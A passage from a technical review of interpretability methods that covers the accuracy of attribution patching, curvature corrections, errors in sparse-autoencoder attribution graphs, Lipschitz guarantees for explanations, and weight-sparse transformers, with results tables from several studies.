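Small gain can still help indirectly. Low gain in the early layers makes the two prompts' activations more similar, which shortens $\Delta$. Halving $\Delta$ roughly halves the effect but cuts the curvature bound to a quarter. This advantage disappears if later layers double the activations again, because that quadruples $M$. A cap on gain also leaves less room for activation plateaus, where the gradient is close to zero even if the full patch has a large effect.

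The curvature bound doesn't apply to ReLU networks, because their gradient jumps whenever a neuron switches on or off. If the rest of the network is linear, attribution patching is exact until the patch switches a neuron, at which point the slope can change abruptly.

### How accurate the shortcut is

Early results were poor. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) compared both kinds of patching on a small model that completes documentation for Python functions. The estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects ($R^2=0.27$), which were typically about half as large as estimated. For the worst outliers, the score changed quickly at the start of the patch and then levelled off.

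Even so, on two of three tasks the shortcut recovered previously known circuits better than an older method based on activation patching. A search for the most important connections can tolerate inaccurate estimates if the ranking is roughly right. Missing an important component altogether is a more serious problem, and Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identified two kinds of failure that cause it.

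Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, correct for curvature directly. If $H$ is the Hessian of $F$, the error is

$$\tfrac12\Delta^\top H\Delta+\text{a remainder of order }\|\Delta\|^3.$$

One more backward pass gives the first term without computing all of $H$. Dividing a long patch into steps and correcting each one separately reduces the bound on the remainder by a factor of the square of the number of steps. The table shows the average error for the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

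| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, choosing a name | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, choosing a name | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, choosing a name | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, predicting a later year | 19.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, recalling a fact | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B, recalling a fact | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

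The correction worked well for choosing names in two of the three models. In the third, Pythia, it made the estimates worse because the patches were too long for a single step. The correction hardly helped with facts. With enough steps, it should become exact for any smooth score, so either the slope changes very abruptly along the patches for facts or something other than curvature contributes to the error.

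The corrected estimates also gave better circuits. One attention head in GPT-2 was the seventh most important for choosing a name. Attribution patching ranked it 27th, and the corrected estimate ranked it 12th.

Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network after a patched neuron was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own activation function, and that the two were almost uncorrelated. Giving one layer a straighter activation function would therefore do little to improve estimates in that layer. A smoothness constraint would have to straighten the later layers.

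A later method, from *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026), needs no assumption about curvature. It relies on the finding that, on a given prompt, the estimates for many components are wrong in the same direction. The method measures a small sample of components exactly, shifts the remaining estimates by the sample's median error, and uses the rest of the computing budget to check the largest estimates. With 256 exact measurements per layer of Gemma 2 9B, the average error was 17–26% lower than when the same computing time was used only to check the largest estimates.

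An attention head's typical error on earlier prompts can be used to correct its average effect on new ones. This correction cut the error in the averages by 75–79% for factual recall in two Qwen models, but raised it by 52% when Qwen2.5 7B had to choose a name.

These corrections weaken the case for training smoother networks just to make circuits easier to find, because they work on existing models without reducing their accuracy. It's also unclear how much a smoothness constraint would help, since no published study seems to have compared attribution patching's error in smooth and ordinary versions of the same network.

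### Jumps that come from the sparse autoencoder

When the components are SAE latents, much of the error can come from the SAE. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) studied *attribution graphs*, which use gradients to estimate how each latent in one layer affects the latents in the next. A TopK SAE keeps only the k most active latents, so a small change can remove one latent and bring in another at nearly full strength. In five pairs of TopK SAEs, setting one latent to zero changed which latents were selected in the next layer 74–89% of the time.

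A standard attribution graph assumes that the same SAE latents stay selected. For one pair of layers in a version of Pythia-70M, its median error was 79% of the true change with TopK SAEs, but 7.5% with ReLU SAEs, whose latents switch on gradually. Applying the TopK rule again to the predicted scores reduced the TopK error to 13%. Li proves that reapplying the rule makes the prediction exact if the network's computation is linear along the change, so the remaining 13% comes from the network's curvature. Most of the error on this pair would therefore have remained even if the network had been perfectly linear.

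However, predicting the latents more accurately didn't make predictions of the model's behaviour more accurate. Li put the predicted latents back into Pythia-70M and measured how well they predicted its preference for the correct verb form. The average error was 0.285 with the second selection and 0.146 without it, compared with 0.237 for predicting no change. When latents enter and leave the selection, the SAE's output changes more than the model's activations do. Normally the SAE's reconstruction error changes to make up the difference, but the test held that error fixed.

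### Circuit size in an adversarially trained model

The most direct evidence that smoother networks have smaller circuits comes from the GPT-2 copies that Elimadi trained with and without adversarial attacks. Elimadi ranked all the connections using a version of attribution patching that averages the gradient over several points along the patch. Elimadi then kept the highest-ranked connections and gave the others their values from the second prompt. *Faithfulness* is the share of the score difference between the two prompts that the kept connections preserve. The table shows how many connections it took to reach each level of faithfulness on the task of choosing a name.

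| Faithfulness | Ordinary copy | Robust copy |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The robust copy needs fewer connections than the ordinary copy to reproduce its behaviour almost completely, but more to reproduce it roughly. Reaching 95% faithfulness takes about half of the ordinary copy's connections. At high faithfulness, the robust copies' circuits were smaller by a factor of 2 to 8, and this advantage also appeared with other attack strengths and another training corpus. The counts are approximate because Elimadi tested only certain circuit sizes.

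The robust copy may really use fewer connections, but the search may also have missed smaller circuits in either copy. If adversarial training also lowered the network's curvature, the gradient-based ranking would be more accurate for the robust copy, and the search would find a smaller circuit there even if both copies worked the same way. Ranking the connections of both copies by exact activation patching would help distinguish the two explanations.

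### What a Lipschitz constant guarantees about an explanation

Small gain is more directly useful for checking an explanation than for finding a circuit. Suppose an explanation predicts a layer's activations as $\hat h$ when they are really $h$, and the difference has length $e$. If the rest of the network has Lipschitz constant $K$, replacing $h$ with $\hat h$ moves the output by at most

$$Ke.$$

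This holds for any $\hat h$ within that distance, so nobody has to run the network to check it.

If $K$ is 10 and $e$ is 0.01, the output moves by at most 0.1. If the only known bound is $10^{264}$, as for the transformer that matched an ordinary baseline, the same error could in theory move the output by $10^{262}$. Guaranteeing a change of at most 0.1 would take an error below $10^{-265}$, far smaller than the rounding error in the activations. (An explanation of a middle layer needs a bound only for the layers after it, which would be lower.)

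Even a constant of 10 doesn't guarantee that a small error will leave the model's prediction unchanged. An error of 0.01 could change the output by up to 0.1, using the root-mean-square measure of Newhouse and colleagues. In a language model with around 50,000 output scores, that could be a change of 22 in one score and none in the others, which would be enough to overturn almost any prediction. Current SAEs also have errors much larger than 0.01. One of the Pythia-70M SAEs that Li used leaves 12.5% of the variance unexplained, so its typical error is about 35% of the activations' typical distance from their mean.

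The requirements become stricter when an explanation covers several layers. Suppose it describes each of twelve layers with an error of 0.01. If every layer has a gain of at most 1, the errors can add up to 0.12. If every layer can double a change, they can add up to

$$0.01\times(1+2+4+\dots+2^{11})\approx 41.$$

Both figures hold only if each layer's explanation stays accurate when its input is slightly wrong. Gupte and colleagues derived a bound that guarantees this only for SAEs with a finite Lipschitz constant, so it does not cover TopK SAEs.

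A worst-case guarantee doesn't necessarily require small gain in every direction. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) propose borrowing from renormalisation, a set of methods physicists use to describe a system at a coarse scale while keeping track of the fine detail they leave out. The aim is to guarantee that no change confined to the omitted detail can move a chosen measure of behaviour by more than some ε.

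A Lipschitz bound could give such a guarantee, with $\varepsilon=Ke$, but $K$ only needs to cover the directions that the explanation leaves out. Suppose a network has a gain of 100 along the directions an explanation keeps and 0.1 along those it discards. If the discarded part has length 0.01, leaving it out changes the output by at most 0.001, while a bound based on the overall constant of 100 would only limit the change to 1. Constraining only the discarded directions might also reduce accuracy less than capping every direction. It is difficult to identify those directions and prove that their gain stays small on every input. Greenspan and colleagues present a research agenda and expect rigorous results first in toy models.

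*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) looks for circuits that provably match the network over a continuous region of inputs, not only on sampled ones. Such proofs have to bound how much the activations can vary within the region, so they should be easier in a network with small gain. *Certified Circuits* (2026) instead guarantees that a search would choose the same components if the set of example inputs were somewhat different. The method works with any search algorithm and doesn't require the network to be smooth.

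### Small connections and few connections

A bound on gain limits the combined strength of a layer's connections but not their number. For example, the weight matrix of a layer with ten inputs and ten outputs could be the identity, which copies each input to one output and has 10 connections. It could also have 0.8 on the diagonal and −0.2 everywhere else, which makes 100 connections. Both matrices are orthogonal, so all their singular values are 1, and both layers are linear, so they have no curvature.

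An interpreter can't simplify the second layer by ignoring its small connections. If every input is 1, each output is

$$0.8-9\times0.2=-1,$$

whereas the large connection alone would give 0.8. A penalty on the spectral or Frobenius norm treats the two layers the same. The sum of the absolute entries does not, because it is 10 for the first layer and 26 for the second.

Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, use this sum to look for sparse connections in existing language models. They train one TopK SAE on the input to an MLP and another on its output. Let $J$ be the Jacobian of the function from the first SAE's latents to the second's. The training loss is the two reconstruction errors plus

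$$\frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}|J_{ij}|,$$

where $k$ is the number of active latents in each SAE. Only the entries between active latents can be nonzero, so with $k=32$ there are at most 1,024 to compute for each token, instead of the roughly one billion entries that two SAEs with 32,000 latents each would otherwise require.

Farnik and colleagues had to find directions that gave sparse latents, good reconstructions and sparse connections together. Sparse connections alone would be easy to get, because every matrix becomes diagonal when its inputs and outputs are written in terms of its singular vectors, but those directions need not correspond to sparse or meaningful features. With a moderate penalty, their SAEs had far fewer strong connections than ordinary ones, slightly worse reconstructions and similar automated interpretability scores. The connections were also sparser in a trained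 model than in the same model with random weights, so the method seems to pick up structure that the model learned.

A sparse Jacobian could be misleading if the MLP were strongly curved, because a connection with no effect when an input changes slightly might still matter when it changes a lot. To check this, Farnik and colleagues subtracted 1 from input latents whose median value was 2.5. In 97.7% of input-output pairs, the Jacobian predicted the change in the output latent almost exactly. So a single MLP layer can be close to linear in its latents even in a model with no smoothness constraint. The curvature that Zhang and Wang measured builds up over all the layers after a patch, including attention, which this method doesn't yet cover.

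### Interference weights

Superposition creates connections between features even where those connections serve no function. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) examines them in the toy model that compresses features with $W$ and reads them back with $W^\top$, where the effective connections between features are the entries of $W^\top W$. When five features form a pentagon in a plane, each has a connection of 1 to itself and connections of 0.31 or −0.81 to the other four. Only the 5 self-connections do the model's intended job. The other 20 are *interference weights*, which exist only because the features share dimensions.

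Interference weights are hard to remove when some are larger than some of the useful weights. This happens in a more complicated toy model that Olah and colleagues built, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, and it seems to happen in real language models. One way to tell the two kinds apart is to delete each weight and see whether the loss rises, but a large model has far too many pairs of features for this. Comparing models trained from different random seeds also gives a clue, because useful weights tend to be similar across the models while interference weights tend to differ.

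Olah and colleagues think interference weights may be the main obstacle to describing a model's circuits in general rather than one prompt at a time, though they call their note on this very preliminary.

A smoothness constraint reduces interference relative to the useful weights only if it makes the network drop features or move them apart. If it shrinks every feature equally, the useful weights shrink as much as the interference. Adversarial training puts pressure on a network to reduce interference, but Elimadi's circuits don't show whether robust models have fewer interference weights, because the circuits connect whole attention heads and MLP blocks, not individual features.

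### Weight-sparse transformers

The most direct way to get circuits with few connections is to train a network that has few connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), using small transformers that predict Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

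They then chose 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each one, they searched for the smallest set of neurons and channels that could still do the task when everything else was held at its average activation. (A channel is a single coordinate of the residual stream or of an attention head.) The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss on the training data.

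The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. Removing the few nodes in a task's circuit badly damaged the model's performance on that task, so these circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

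A second circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. This average should shrink as the list gets longer, so the researchers predicted that the model would start to fail on long nested lists. The model did fail on these lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability.

This circuit also shows how a cap on gain could interfere with a clear mechanism. After the averaging step, another attention head turns the result into a yes-or-no decision. The signal is inversely proportional to the length of the text, so to tell nested lists from flat ones, that head must respond more steeply as the text gets longer. Weight sparsity permits this because it doesn't limit how strong a single connection can be.

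The sparse weights also seem easier to understand one at a time. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models have their own explanation, far more than in ordinary models.

Making the weights of a fixed-size model sparser makes it worse at predicting code. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights is both more capable and easier to interpret, but Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability. They also had trouble keeping the circuits interpretable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. In harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

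They don't expect to train frontier models this way. Instead, they have begun training sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with learned maps that translate between the two sets of activations. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model. This made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark.
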